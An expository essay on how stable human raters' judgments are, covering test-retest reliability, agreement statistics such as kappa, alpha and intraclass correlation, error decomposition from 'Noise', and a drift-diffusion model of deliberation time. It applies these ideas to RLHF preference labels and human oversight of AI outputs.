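# Deliberation Time and the Stability of Human Judgments

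## What it means for a judgment to be stable

A judgment is stable if the person who made it would make it again, given the same item and the same question on another occasion. People who label data, answer surveys, make forecasts or check the output of AI systems often make unstable judgments. Such people are called raters, whether they are paid annotators or doctors reviewing a diagnostic program. How much the instability matters, and whether more time would fix it, depends on its cause.

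In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, a rater scored a neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. A single rater also gave a bare exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who report both cases in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that the neutral reply can look either balanced or evasive, and that the rater noticed a different side of it each time. That is plausible, but several other explanations fit the two scores equally well.

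The gap could be chance, since a 100-point scale is fine-grained and moods and attention vary. The rater could have read many other replies in the meantime and formed a better idea of what a good one looks like. They could also have changed their mind about whether chatbots should take sides. The people running the task could have reworded the instructions, in which case the rater answered two different questions. Or the rater may never have had an opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same survey question at different times correlated only weakly on several political issues. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on later work about "non-attitudes", the answers people give to questions on which they hold no view, in order to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

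More observations would help distinguish between these explanations. If the rater learned something or really changed their mind, a third score should stay near 54. If the difference was due to chance, further scores should vary around the same centre as before. If a new instruction caused the change, other raters' scores should move in the same direction.

### Stability, agreement and accuracy

Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. Agreement between raters is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item. Accuracy is how often a judgment matches an answer that someone can check independently of the rater. Researchers usually measure self-agreement by giving raters some of their old items again after an interval, and the consistency they find is called test-retest reliability. Amidei (2020) notes in *Aligning Intraobserver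 Agreement by Transitivity* that repeating items lengthens the job, and that tired raters relax their standards.

People easily confuse the three measures, so an invented example may help. Raters A and B check four chatbot answers to arithmetic problems on Monday and again on Thursday, marking each answer R for right or W for wrong. Only the first answer is right, so a perfect rater would write RWWW both times.

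| What happens | A: Monday, Thursday | B: Monday, Thursday | Self-agreement | Agreement between raters (same day) | Accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | RRRR, RRRR | RRRR, RRRR | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Opposed habits | RRRR, RRRR | WWWW, WWWW | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Scattered slips | WWWW, RRWW | RWRW, RWWR | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Joint switch | RRRR, WWWW | RRRR, WWWW | 0% | 100% | 50% |

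A manager who looked only at the two kinds of agreement would choose the raters with the shared mistake, who are the least accurate. The raters with scattered slips are the most accurate, though they look unreliable because they agree with themselves no more often than chance.

When items have one right answer, accuracy limits how often raters can contradict themselves. A rater who gives two different answers to such an item must be wrong at least once, so a rater whose accuracy is *a* on each occasion can contradict themselves on at most 2(1 − *a*) of the items. That limit is half the items at 75% accuracy, a tenth at 95%, and none at 100%. Low self-agreement on these items therefore proves that there are errors, but perfect self-agreement is possible at any level of accuracy, including zero.

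This fits how the content-analysis scholar Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks the three as evidence about data. Stability is the weakest. Agreement between independent raters is stronger, because it falls both when raters disagree with each other and when they contradict their own earlier judgments. A match with a trusted standard is strongest, but such standards are rare, and a project that had one for every item would have little need for raters. He therefore recommends agreement between raters as the working measure. His recommendation assumes that raters are interchangeable, which suits the coding of documents better than questions of taste.

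Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Consistency is Key* that agreement between raters and raters' agreement with their own earlier labels can together reveal why raters disagree. They argued that raters who contradict each other but not themselves probably hold different and perhaps equally valid views, while raters who do both face an ambiguous or difficult item, or are working badly. They expected it to be rare for raters to change their labels together and still agree with each other, since this would take a systematic error or a shift in the values of a whole population. Their small experiment did not support the scheme. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks twice, two weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels about three times in four. Two researchers then tagged items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the tags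 did not explain the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other about the tags, so the tags may be at fault rather than the scheme. Either way, agreement scores cannot yet be relied on to show that an item is subjective.

### What "more time" can mean

An employer who gives raters more time per item might be getting any of three things: a longer look, where the rater spends more time on a single judgment before answering; a second look at once, where the rater judges the same item again straight after the first judgment; or a second look after a delay, where the rater judges it again hours or weeks later.

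A rater who spends longer on an item still gives only one answer, which doesn't show whether they would have answered differently on another day. If the rater judges the item a second time, someone has to decide whether to average the two answers, keep the later one, or treat any difference as a warning about the item.

The delay between two judgments matters because raters may remember their first answer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein observe in *Noise* (2021) that people who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer, partly to save effort and partly to stay consistent (quoted in Hai-Jew's 2023 review, *Improving human decision-making by reducing bias and noise*). Two matching answers a minute apart may therefore show only that the rater remembers the first. No interval removes both this problem and the opposite one, because waiting weakens the memory but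 also gives the rater time to learn, hear the news or receive new instructions, which makes a changed answer harder to interpret.

### The parts of an error

*Noise* also supplies a way to say what extra time might repair. The book treats a judgment as a measurement whose instrument is a human mind. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of the errors. In a form suited to repeated judgments:

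judgment = true value + shared bias + the rater's own leaning + occasion noise

Shared bias is the error that raters have in common. The book divides the rater's own leaning into level noise and stable pattern noise. Level noise is a steady difference between people, as when one cancer doctor always draws larger tumour outlines than another. Stable pattern noise is a person's lasting reaction to particular kinds of case. Occasion noise comes from circumstances at the time of judging. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives tiredness and time pressure as examples.

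Suppose a reply deserves 60 points. Raters in general are too impressed by its fluent style and add 10, but this rater is also strict and takes off 4. On Monday a good mood adds 6, which makes 72. On Thursday tiredness takes off 7, which makes 59. The Thursday score is almost exactly right only because the errors happen to offset each other.

Subtracting one score from the other cancels everything except occasion noise: 72 − 59 = 6 − (−7) = 13. Self-agreement can therefore reveal only occasion noise, while comparing two raters also reveals differences in their leanings. Shared bias cancels in both comparisons, so only a check against the true value can reveal it. The subtraction assumes that the rater's leaning and the shared bias did not change between Monday and Thursday. If the rater learned something, or the instructions changed, the 13 points include that effect too. A systematic change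 in one direction, in one rater or a group, is drift. It needs separate treatment because averaging over occasions will not remove it.

Over many judgments, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, an equation Kahneman calls trivial and extremely important in his interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Noise squared is in turn the sum of the squares of level, stable pattern and occasion noise. Suppose the shared bias is 10 points, the spread of leanings is 6 and the spread of occasion noise is 8. The mean squared error is then 100 + 36 + 64 = 200, a typical error of about 14 points. Removing all the occasion noise would reduce it to 136, a typical error of nearly 12, so the raters would be perfectly stable but only slightly more accurate. With different numbers the gain could be large, so anyone planning to pay for stability needs some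 idea of the proportions first.

A second look can reduce occasion noise if the two answers are averaged and the passing influences on them are independent. Averaging then halves the occasion term, from 64 to 32 in the example. If the rater remembers and repeats the first answer, the term stays at 64 even though self-agreement looks perfect. Averaging does not reduce the rater's leaning or the shared bias, because both answers contain them in full. Keeping only the later answer helps only if it is better than the first.

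The effect of giving raters more time is harder to predict than the effect of averaging their judgments. More time could reduce occasion noise if the noise came from hasty reading. Unlike averaging, it could also reduce shared bias if the bias came from something that every hurried rater missed. For example, a rater who has time to do the sum may stop trusting an answer because of its fluent style. More time could also reduce a personal leaning that comes from a misread instruction. But a leaning that comes from the rater's values has no reason to shrink with time, and a rater may spend the extra minute finding arguments for a first impression. Which of these effects occurs has to be tested, and may differ between kinds of judgment.

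### Preference labels and oversight verdicts

Two uses of human judgment in AI make these distinctions important. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Second, they collect preference labels, in which a rater chooses between replies or scores one, and use them to train a reward model that predicts which reply raters would favour. Third, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its replies high scores. The most common kind of reward model scores each reply separately. If the first of two replies scores *d* higher than the second, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

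If raters choose one reply over another three times out of four, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores is about 1.1, regardless of why the fourth choice differed. That record could come from one rater who wavers or from four raters with settled views, one of whom disagrees. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% choice can reflect a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that the same record can also come from people with no preference, or from the order in which the replies appeared. A preference label also doesn't show that the chosen reply is correct. Lambert points out that the reply only has to beat the alternatives shown, and all of the replies may be incorrect.

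The other use is the oversight verdict, a human decision that an AI output or action is correct, acceptable or safe. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Part of that work is detecting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. A senior radiologist gives such a verdict when checking a program's reading of a head scan, and so does a programmer who lets an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, go on to its next command. Some verdicts can be checked against a fact, such as whether the scan shows a haemorrhage. In those cases, a reviewer who approves a wrong or unsafe output has made a false positive, and one who approves everything will repeat the same false positives if shown the same outputs next week, with perfect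 self-agreement. In other cases there is no such fact, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against.

### When there is no true value

Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Nobody can look up the answer as they could the name of a president. Questions of taste and value like this one may have no true answer. If so, accuracy is undefined, and so is shared bias, because the average rater has nothing to be wrong about. According to *Noise*, as Hai-Jew quotes it, the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments". Anyone can still measure variability by collecting several judgments of the same thing.

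That variability is not necessarily a fault. Kahneman, in the interview with Nesterak, defines noise as unwanted variability and says that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. On questions of taste, a rater's own leaning is therefore what the question is meant to measure, rather than an error.

Occasion noise is harder to excuse, even though we can no longer object that it takes the rater away from the truth. One objection is that a label should reflect something about the person, and an answer that depends on the hour mostly reflects when the question was asked. Ghafouri and colleagues accordingly count consistency over time among the marks of a genuine preference, along with consistency across equivalent wordings, coherence with the person's related attitudes, and success in predicting what the person chooses. Another objection concerns institutions. Kahneman's main interest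 was in organisations that want their members to judge consistently, and people subject to a decision can reasonably object if it depended on the reviewer's mood, even where there was no single correct decision.

Neither argument shows that stability is enough to make a judgment sound. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent but may be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. A change is not always a defect either, since a person can reconsider a hard moral question and reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. The first step with such questions is to find out whether the rater had a view, and a second answer provides only part of the evidence.

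## Measuring whether raters agree with themselves

The calculations in a test-retest study are easy. Most of the difficulty comes from earlier choices, such as which items to repeat and how long to wait before repeating them.

### Running a test-retest

The organiser first chooses which items to repeat. A random sample shows how stable the labels in the whole dataset are. A sample of hard items will usually give a lower figure, and a sample balanced across categories gives rare categories more weight than they have in the dataset. In Kuzman and Ljubešić's *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a rater sorted news articles into 17 topics and then repeated 339 of them, balanced by topic and language. Weather therefore counted for about as much as sport in the retest, although sport made up about 15% of the training collection and weather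 less than 1%.

The next step is to hide the old labels, as Kuzman and Ljubešić did. It also helps if raters don't know which items are repeats. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven software professionals for 60 estimates each of how long programming jobs would take. Six of the jobs were repeated at least a month later, and the other 48 were included to make the repeats harder to notice.

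After setting the interval, discussed below, the organiser shuffles the items and swaps the positions of any shown side by side. A rater who always picks the reply on the left would have perfect self-agreement if the layout stayed the same. Swapping every pair reduces that self-agreement to zero, which more accurately reflects that the rater isn't reading the replies.

The organiser then collects the second set of answers under the same instructions and, before computing any statistic, records who failed to return. In the experiment in *Consistency is Key*, 30 people began the first task and only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. People who return may be more conscientious than people who don't, so their self-agreement could be higher than the original group's would have been.

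When raters choose between pairs, Amidei proposes avoiding the second session by checking whether their choices are transitive. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. However, random answers often pass this check. For three items, 13 of the 27 possible sets of answers (48%) are transitive if ties are allowed, and 6 of 8 (75%) if they are not. Amidei therefore considers the method unsuitable for forced choices. It also works poorly for vague criteria such as overall quality, because a rater can compare one pair on grammar and the next on fluency without changing their mind.

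### Turning the answers into a number

Suppose a rater decides whether each of 200 comments is offensive, and does so again two weeks later. The numbers below are invented.

| | Second time: offensive | Second time: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time: offensive | 34 | 32 | 66 |
| First time: not offensive | 20 | 114 | 134 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

Percentage self-agreement is the share of items that got the same label twice, here (34 + 114)/200 = 74%. It is easy to understand, but some of those matches would have occurred even if the rater had scattered the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out, with *P*ₒ for the observed agreement and *P*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

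kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

The rater labeled 33% of the comments "offensive" in the first round and 27% in the second. If the labels had been assigned at random at those rates, the two rounds would match on 0.33 × 0.27 + 0.67 × 0.73 = 58% of the comments. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.38, which puts the rater a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect consistency.

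Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Here *D*ₒ is 26%. *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 400, of which 120 are "offensive", would differ. This is 42%, so alpha is also about 0.38. Alpha and kappa are only approximately equivalent for two complete sets of category labels, although James describes them as equivalent. A rater who called every comment offensive in the first round and none in the second would have a kappa of 0 and an alpha close to −1, because the change in habit counts as part of chance in kappa but as disagreement in alpha. Alpha's practical advantages are that it can be calculated when some repeats are missing and can count a small change in a score as less disagreement than a large one.

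Both statistics give odd results when one label is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two raters who see 100 posts, one of them hateful. One rater finds it and the other marks everything as harmless. They agree on 99 posts, but their kappa is 0. The calculation is the same when one person rates the posts on two different days. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.99 for the same data. The percentage and AC1 reflect how rarely the labels differ, while kappa reflects the lack of evidence, with only one hateful post, that the raters can recognise such posts. Reporting the whole 2×2 table avoids having to choose between the statistics and also shows the direction of the changes. In the invented example, 32 comments moved out of "offensive" and 20 moved in, which might be the start of drift or just luck.

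For scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items. In a retest of one rater:

intraclass correlation = variance between items/(variance between items + variance between occasions)

If a rater's occasion noise has a standard deviation of 8 points on a 100-point scale, and their usual scores for different replies have a standard deviation of 16, the intraclass correlation is 256/(256 + 64) = 0.80. If the replies are closer in quality and their usual scores have a standard deviation of only 8, the correlation falls to 0.50. The rater's noise is still 8 points, but the replies are harder to tell apart, so it helps to report the noise in points as well. Hopkins (2000), in *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science*, calls this the typical error, the standard deviation of one individual's repeated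 measurements, and lists it alongside the retest correlation and any systematic change in the mean.

The intraclass correlation has several versions that differ in two ways that matter in a retest, so readers need to know which one a paper used. First, if a rater scores every reply 10 points higher the second time, the shift lowers the correlation only in versions that measure absolute agreement rather than consistency. Second, some versions describe the average of several scores rather than a single score. With independent noise, averaging two scores in the first example would raise the figure from 0.80 to 0.89.

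Researchers judge whether a value is good mostly by convention. James notes that medical and psychological researchers often want an intraclass correlation above 0.75, and that the verbal grades for kappa, from "poor" to "almost perfect", have no universally accepted thresholds.

### What 74% self-agreement implies

A percentage becomes easier to interpret with a simple model of the rater. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the rater gives their usual answer to an item with probability *p*. Their two answers match if both are the usual one, which has probability *p*², or if both are the unusual one, which has probability (1 − *p*)². So:

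self-agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A rater who always gives their usual answer has a self-agreement of 100%, and one who flips a coin has 50%. Solving the equation for *p*, the probability of giving the usual answer, gives *p* = (1 + √(2*s* − 1))/2, where *s* is self-agreement. When the raters in *Consistency is Key* judged whether texts were offensive, they repeated their own label 74.4% of the time, so *p* = (1 + √0.488)/2, or about 0.85.

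A rater who contradicts themselves on a quarter of the items may be departing from their usual answer only 15% of the time. Contradictions are more frequent than departures because either of the two labels can be the departure. On this model, a single label matches the rater's usual answer 85% of the time. If two labels match, the chance that they are the usual answer is 0.721/0.744, or 97%. If they conflict, each is equally likely to be the usual answer. These figures don't show whether the usual answer is correct.

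The estimate of 0.85 depends on strong assumptions, including that *p* is the same for every item. The same 74.4% would also result if the rater always gave the same label on 49% of the items and flipped a coin on the other 51%. The average chance of giving the usual answer would then be 74%, not 85%, and all of the instability would be in about half of the dataset. In general, 74.4% self-agreement fits any average between about 74% and 85%. A third judgment of every item would not distinguish the two cases, since all three labels would match on about 62% of items in both. With four judgments, all the labels would match on about 52% of items if *p* is constant and 55% in the mixed case, a difference that takes a large sample to detect. It may be easier to check whether the items whose labels changed have something in common.

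The model also assumes that the two answers are independent. If the rater remembered a fifth of their first answers and repeated them, the other four-fifths would have to match only 68% of the time to produce 74.4% overall, which gives a *p* of 0.80 for those answers. A change of mind lowers the estimate of *p* instead, because the formula treats someone who is certain of one answer in March and certain of the opposite in April as unstable.

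Self-agreement estimates are also subject to sampling error. For *n* independent repeats, the 95% margin of error on a self-agreement of *s* is roughly 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). With 200 repeats and 74% self-agreement, the margin is about 6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 80%, and *p* from 0.80 to 0.89. Halving the margin takes four times as many repeats. Two hundred repeats by ten people usually give less information than 200 independent ones, because some people are steadier than others and some items are harder. In that case the organiser should calculate the margin by resampling whole raters and whole items rather than individual answers.

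### Self-agreement on language tasks

Few people who build language datasets test whether raters agree with themselves. For the 2025 conference version of *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which held more than 80,000 papers in September 2022, and found 56 that reported self-agreement. Many of the other papers had no human labels to repeat, so the fraction overstates the neglect, but 56 is still very few for a field that depends on labelled text. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Where the papers gave a reason for repeating labels, it was usually quality control, and none suggested that a rater's inconsistency might be informative in itself.

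Their own experiment used two tasks that people tend to consider subjective and two that they tend to consider objective. Raters judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). Each task used items on which the original raters had disagreed a lot.

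| Task | Possible labels | Self-agreement | Agreement between raters | Kappa, self | Kappa, between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The percentages look tolerable, but the kappas look very poor. Raters agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, and with themselves only somewhat more than that. The items were chosen for being contentious, so neither column represents an ordinary dataset. Comparing the columns is more useful, and it shows that on every task raters matched their own past answers better than other people's.

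For two-way labels, if each rater has a steady probability of calling a particular text offensive, expected self-agreement exceeds expected agreement between raters by twice the variance of those probabilities across raters. The gap of 6.1 points on the offence task corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, roughly what would result if half the raters had a 40% chance of calling a typical text offensive and the other half had a 75% chance. If the raters had instead split into two equal and opposed camps, each giving its usual answer 85% of the time, the gap would have been about 24 points. On average, then, the raters had different leanings and a good deal of occasion noise, with little sign of firmly opposed camps, though a few texts could have divided them that way.

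The scheme described in the previous section tries to make this kind of inference item by item, using a grid:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| High self-agreement | Subjective: raters hold different, steady views (14.5% of items) | Straightforward (40%) |
| Low self-agreement | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled (36.5%) | Systematic errors or a shift in values (9%) |

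The percentages show how the 200 items were distributed. Abercrombie and colleagues had predicted that the offence and sentiment tasks would be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks, anaphora and entailment. But offence and anaphora scored higher on both kinds of agreement than sentiment and entailment did. Entailment had the largest share of items in the subjective cell, at 20%, while sentiment had only 10%.

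The other test, against two researchers' tags, also failed, but before the researchers discussed their differences, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.47 on entailment to just 0.02 on anaphora. Each item's self-agreement also came from only 16 people, which gives a figure of 74% a margin of error of about 21 points. Many items must therefore have landed on one side or the other of a line in the grid by luck. Even a correct theory could have failed under these conditions. A proper test would require many more repeats per item and a way to identify subjective items without relying on two people's impressions.

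### How long to wait

A longer interval between ratings gives raters more time to forget their first answers, but also more time for the raters themselves to change. Of the 56 papers in the review, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval, and in most of the rest, raters repeated the items in the same session. In the others, the interval ranged from a few minutes to a year.

Two of the papers deliberately varied the interval between judgments. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) had annotators follow detailed rules to link the words of Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations. They measured self-agreement with an F-score, which combines the share of later links that were also in the earlier version with the share of earlier links that were kept. It was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two and 94.5% after a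 month. The drops are small, but disagreement roughly tripled between one week and one month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), as summarised in *Consistency is Key*, asked people to rate the sentiment of words and phrases on a scale, then repeated the question after anything from a few minutes to a few days. Inconsistency also grew with the delay in that study.

Neither result shows why self-agreement falls over time. Raters may have forgotten their first answers, in which case the early figures were inflated and the later ones are closer to the truth. If they forgot the rules instead, the early figures were fair and the later ones measure something else. Weeks of practice could also change the labels. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask raters after each repeated item whether they remember seeing it. If self-agreement falls with time even among items nobody recognises,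 memory of the first answer is a less likely explanation.

Abercrombie and colleagues chose a two-week interval partly because of these studies and partly because of an earlier study of hate-speech labels by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023). That study used a comparable interval and the same recruitment platform, and its average self-agreement was very close to the 74.2% of the later experiment. The similar results suggest that the figure isn't a chance result from one group of raters, but they don't show that two weeks is the right interval, since both studies used about the same one.

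In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of chatbot responses were overall, in form and in meaning, on a five-point scale. Each rater saw three of the pairs a second time, with left and right reversed and at least 12 other items in between, which gave 24 repeat ratings for each question. Raters gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point.

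Qiu and colleagues call this high stability after a substantial delay, but both rounds of rating together took about an hour, so 12 items would have taken about nine minutes. With only 24 repeats, the margin of error on the 16 matches is about 19 percentage points, and the true rate of large changes could be as high as about 12% even though none were observed. The results are good evidence that the raters were paying attention and were not confused by the reversed layout, but weak evidence of what they would say a month later.

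In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the readings (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began and 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The reader had invented the scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain the low agreement on functions. However, the functions had names but no definitions, which left a lot of room for interpretation.

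Since the reader chose the boundaries and the functions in the same sittings, the interval alone can't explain why self-agreement differed between them either. A rater who answers one question consistently may be inconsistent on another about the same text. Measured agreement also depends on the statistic. In two of the myths, the reader tended to go through much the same functions on each occasion but to start them one step earlier or later. Kappa compares the text line by line, so it counts every line in the shifted stretch as a disagreement. The readings are more alike in their sequence of events than the kappas suggest. Shvets also found that AI models repeated their function labels more consistently than the reader did, and proposes using the human pattern to detect machine-made annotations passed off as human. However, the models' runs were almost simultaneous, and one reader is too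 few to establish what is typical of humans.

Kuzman and Ljubešić's topic labels fall between these cases. Their rater's labels agreed with the same rater's earlier labels at an alpha of 0.80, compared with 0.73 between two raters. They don't report how much time passed between the two rounds of labeling, so we can't tell how much of the 0.80 comes from the rater remembering the earlier labels.

### Do professionals do better?

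Professionals can be inconsistent too, not only crowdworkers, who are often in a hurry and seldom experts. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on the test-retest reliability of professional judgment, most of it from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Average reliability differed between these areas, and also between studies of internal consistency and studies of stability over time, so comparing two professions can mislead if their studies measured different kinds of reliability. Ashton concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager". Grimstad and Jørgensen cite later work in which weather forecasters were far more consistent on average than stockbrokers.

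Medical researchers routinely check an instrument or a scale by having the same person repeat a measurement. *Consistency is Key* cites a 1998 physiotherapy study by Bennell and colleagues, which tested a way of measuring how far a patient's ankle bends during a lunge, both when the same rater repeated the measurement and when different raters took it. Unlike a stored text, a patient's ankle can change between sessions, so a medical retest may mix changes in the patient with changes in the rater. A retest on saved scans or photographs avoids that problem.

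The software estimates are a purer case of judgment. The seven professionals all had master's degrees and consulting experience, and they worked from written specifications that were, if anything, clearer than usual. The higher of a person's two estimates for the same job was on average 71% larger than the lower, and the median difference was 50%. One person estimated 80 hours for a job and later estimated 30. All seven had at least one job where the higher estimate was at least double the lower. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason, because six of the seven said they had spent at least as long on the estimates as they normally would.

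The correlation between first and second estimates was nevertheless 0.7, which many readers would consider respectable. Correlation can remain high even when individual estimates vary by half, because it also reflects the estimators' knowledge that some jobs are much bigger than others. The inconsistency was 36% for the total of the six jobs, compared with 50% for single jobs, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

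Grimstad and Jørgensen had chosen their professionals from an earlier experiment in which 20 people estimated programming tasks and then carried them out, so they knew how accurate each person had been. They picked three accurate estimators, three inaccurate ones and one in between, expecting that the accurate ones might also be more consistent. The correlation between a person's typical error and their typical inconsistency was −0.3, meaning that the more accurate estimators tended to be slightly less consistent. It was negative because of one participant, whose two estimates for a job typically differed by only 11%, the smallest difference in the group, but whose estimates in the earlier experiment had typically missed the actual effort by 81%. Without this person the correlation was 0.4, in the expected direction, but six people are too few to settle the question.

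## Designing a test of extra deliberation time

The easiest way to look for an effect of time is to compare the quick and slow answers that raters have already given. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) made this comparison in *Interrupting the Chain*, using 2,438 judgments of news texts by 504 people. Each person judged whether a human or a machine had written a text and whether its content was real or fake. The median judgment took 34 seconds. Slower judgments were right about the author 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster ones, and right about the content 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3%.

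People chose their own pace, so these figures don't show that making them wait would add seven or nine points to their accuracy. Those who took longer may have been more careful or better informed, and might have done better at any pace. Some texts may have been longer and contained more clues. Accuracy about fake content also fell during the session, so if people sped up, more of the slow answers would have come from early on. Loth and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and leave a fuller statistical model to future work. Such a model could compare each person's slow answers with their own fast ones, but it wouldn't explain why they spent longer on some texts than others.

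Difficulty often biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose raters spend 10 seconds on easy comments and get 95% right, and 40 seconds on hard ones and get 60% right. Slow answers are then much less accurate than fast ones, even if another 10 seconds would have improved the labels on both kinds of comment. The difference in accuracy can therefore favor either fast or slow answers, whatever the true effect of time.

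### A model of thinking time

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff originally developed, shows how both distortions arise and what extra time could do. It treats a choice between two answers as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. In the version set out in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), a decision goes as follows:

1. The rater takes in the question. This takes a fixed time, which doesn't count as part of the decision.
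2. A running total of evidence starts at zero. Evidence for one answer raises it and evidence for the other lowers it.
3. The total moves at an average rate *v*, while random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time pushes it up and down.
4. When the total reaches +*a* or −*a*, the rater stops and gives the matching answer.

The rate *v* expresses how clearly the evidence, as this rater perceives it, favours one answer. The barrier *a* expresses caution, since a rater with a high barrier needs more evidence before answering. If *v* is positive, then:

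chance of the favoured answer = 1/(1 + e^(−2*va*))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*va*)

The first formula is the reward-model formula from the opening section with 2*va* in place of *d*, and the second follows from it. If *P* is the chance of the favoured answer, the total finishes at +*a* with probability *P* and at −*a* otherwise, so its average final value is *a*(2*P* − 1) = *a* · tanh(*va*). The total rises by *v* per unit of time on average, so dividing its average final value by *v* gives the mean time.

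When *v* = 0.5, increasing *a* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of the favoured answer from 62% to 73% but multiplies the mean time by about 3.8. The table adds a third level of caution and other values of *v*, counting the upper barrier as the correct answer. It also gives the self-agreement that would result if the rater judged the item twice, independently.

| Caution (*a*) | Accuracy, *v* = 0.5 | Accuracy, *v* = 0 | Accuracy, *v* = −0.5 | Self-agreement, *v* = ±0.5 | Mean time, *v* = ±0.5 | Mean time, *v* = 0 |
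|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 38% | 53% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 61% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 79% | 3.05 | 4.00 |

When *v* is zero, the evidence favours neither answer. The mean time is then *a*², so a more cautious rater spends much longer on the item and still has a 50% chance of either answer. When *v* is negative, the evidence as the rater sees it points to the wrong answer. This happens to many people with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10p, but it costs 5p. In the model, more caution on such an item lowers accuracy from 38% to 12% while raising self-agreement from 53% to 79%. Self-agreement rises by the same amount when *v* is positive and of the same size, so it can't show whether the extra time improved or reduced accuracy.

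The model also reproduces the problem with comparing fast and slow answers. With caution fixed at 1, a rater takes 0.48 units of time on an easy item with *v* = 2 and is right 98% of the time, but takes 0.92 units on an item with *v* = 0.5 and is right 73% of the time. Slow answers therefore look worse across items, but they look better across raters who differ only in caution. If one rater with fixed caution judges many items with the same *v*, the odds of a right answer are e^(2*va*) however long the answer took. Fast and slow answers are then equally accurate, even though more caution would make both more accurate.

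In this model, choices take longer when preferences are weak, so some researchers treat response time as a measure of preference strength. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) adds response time to the data for a reward model.

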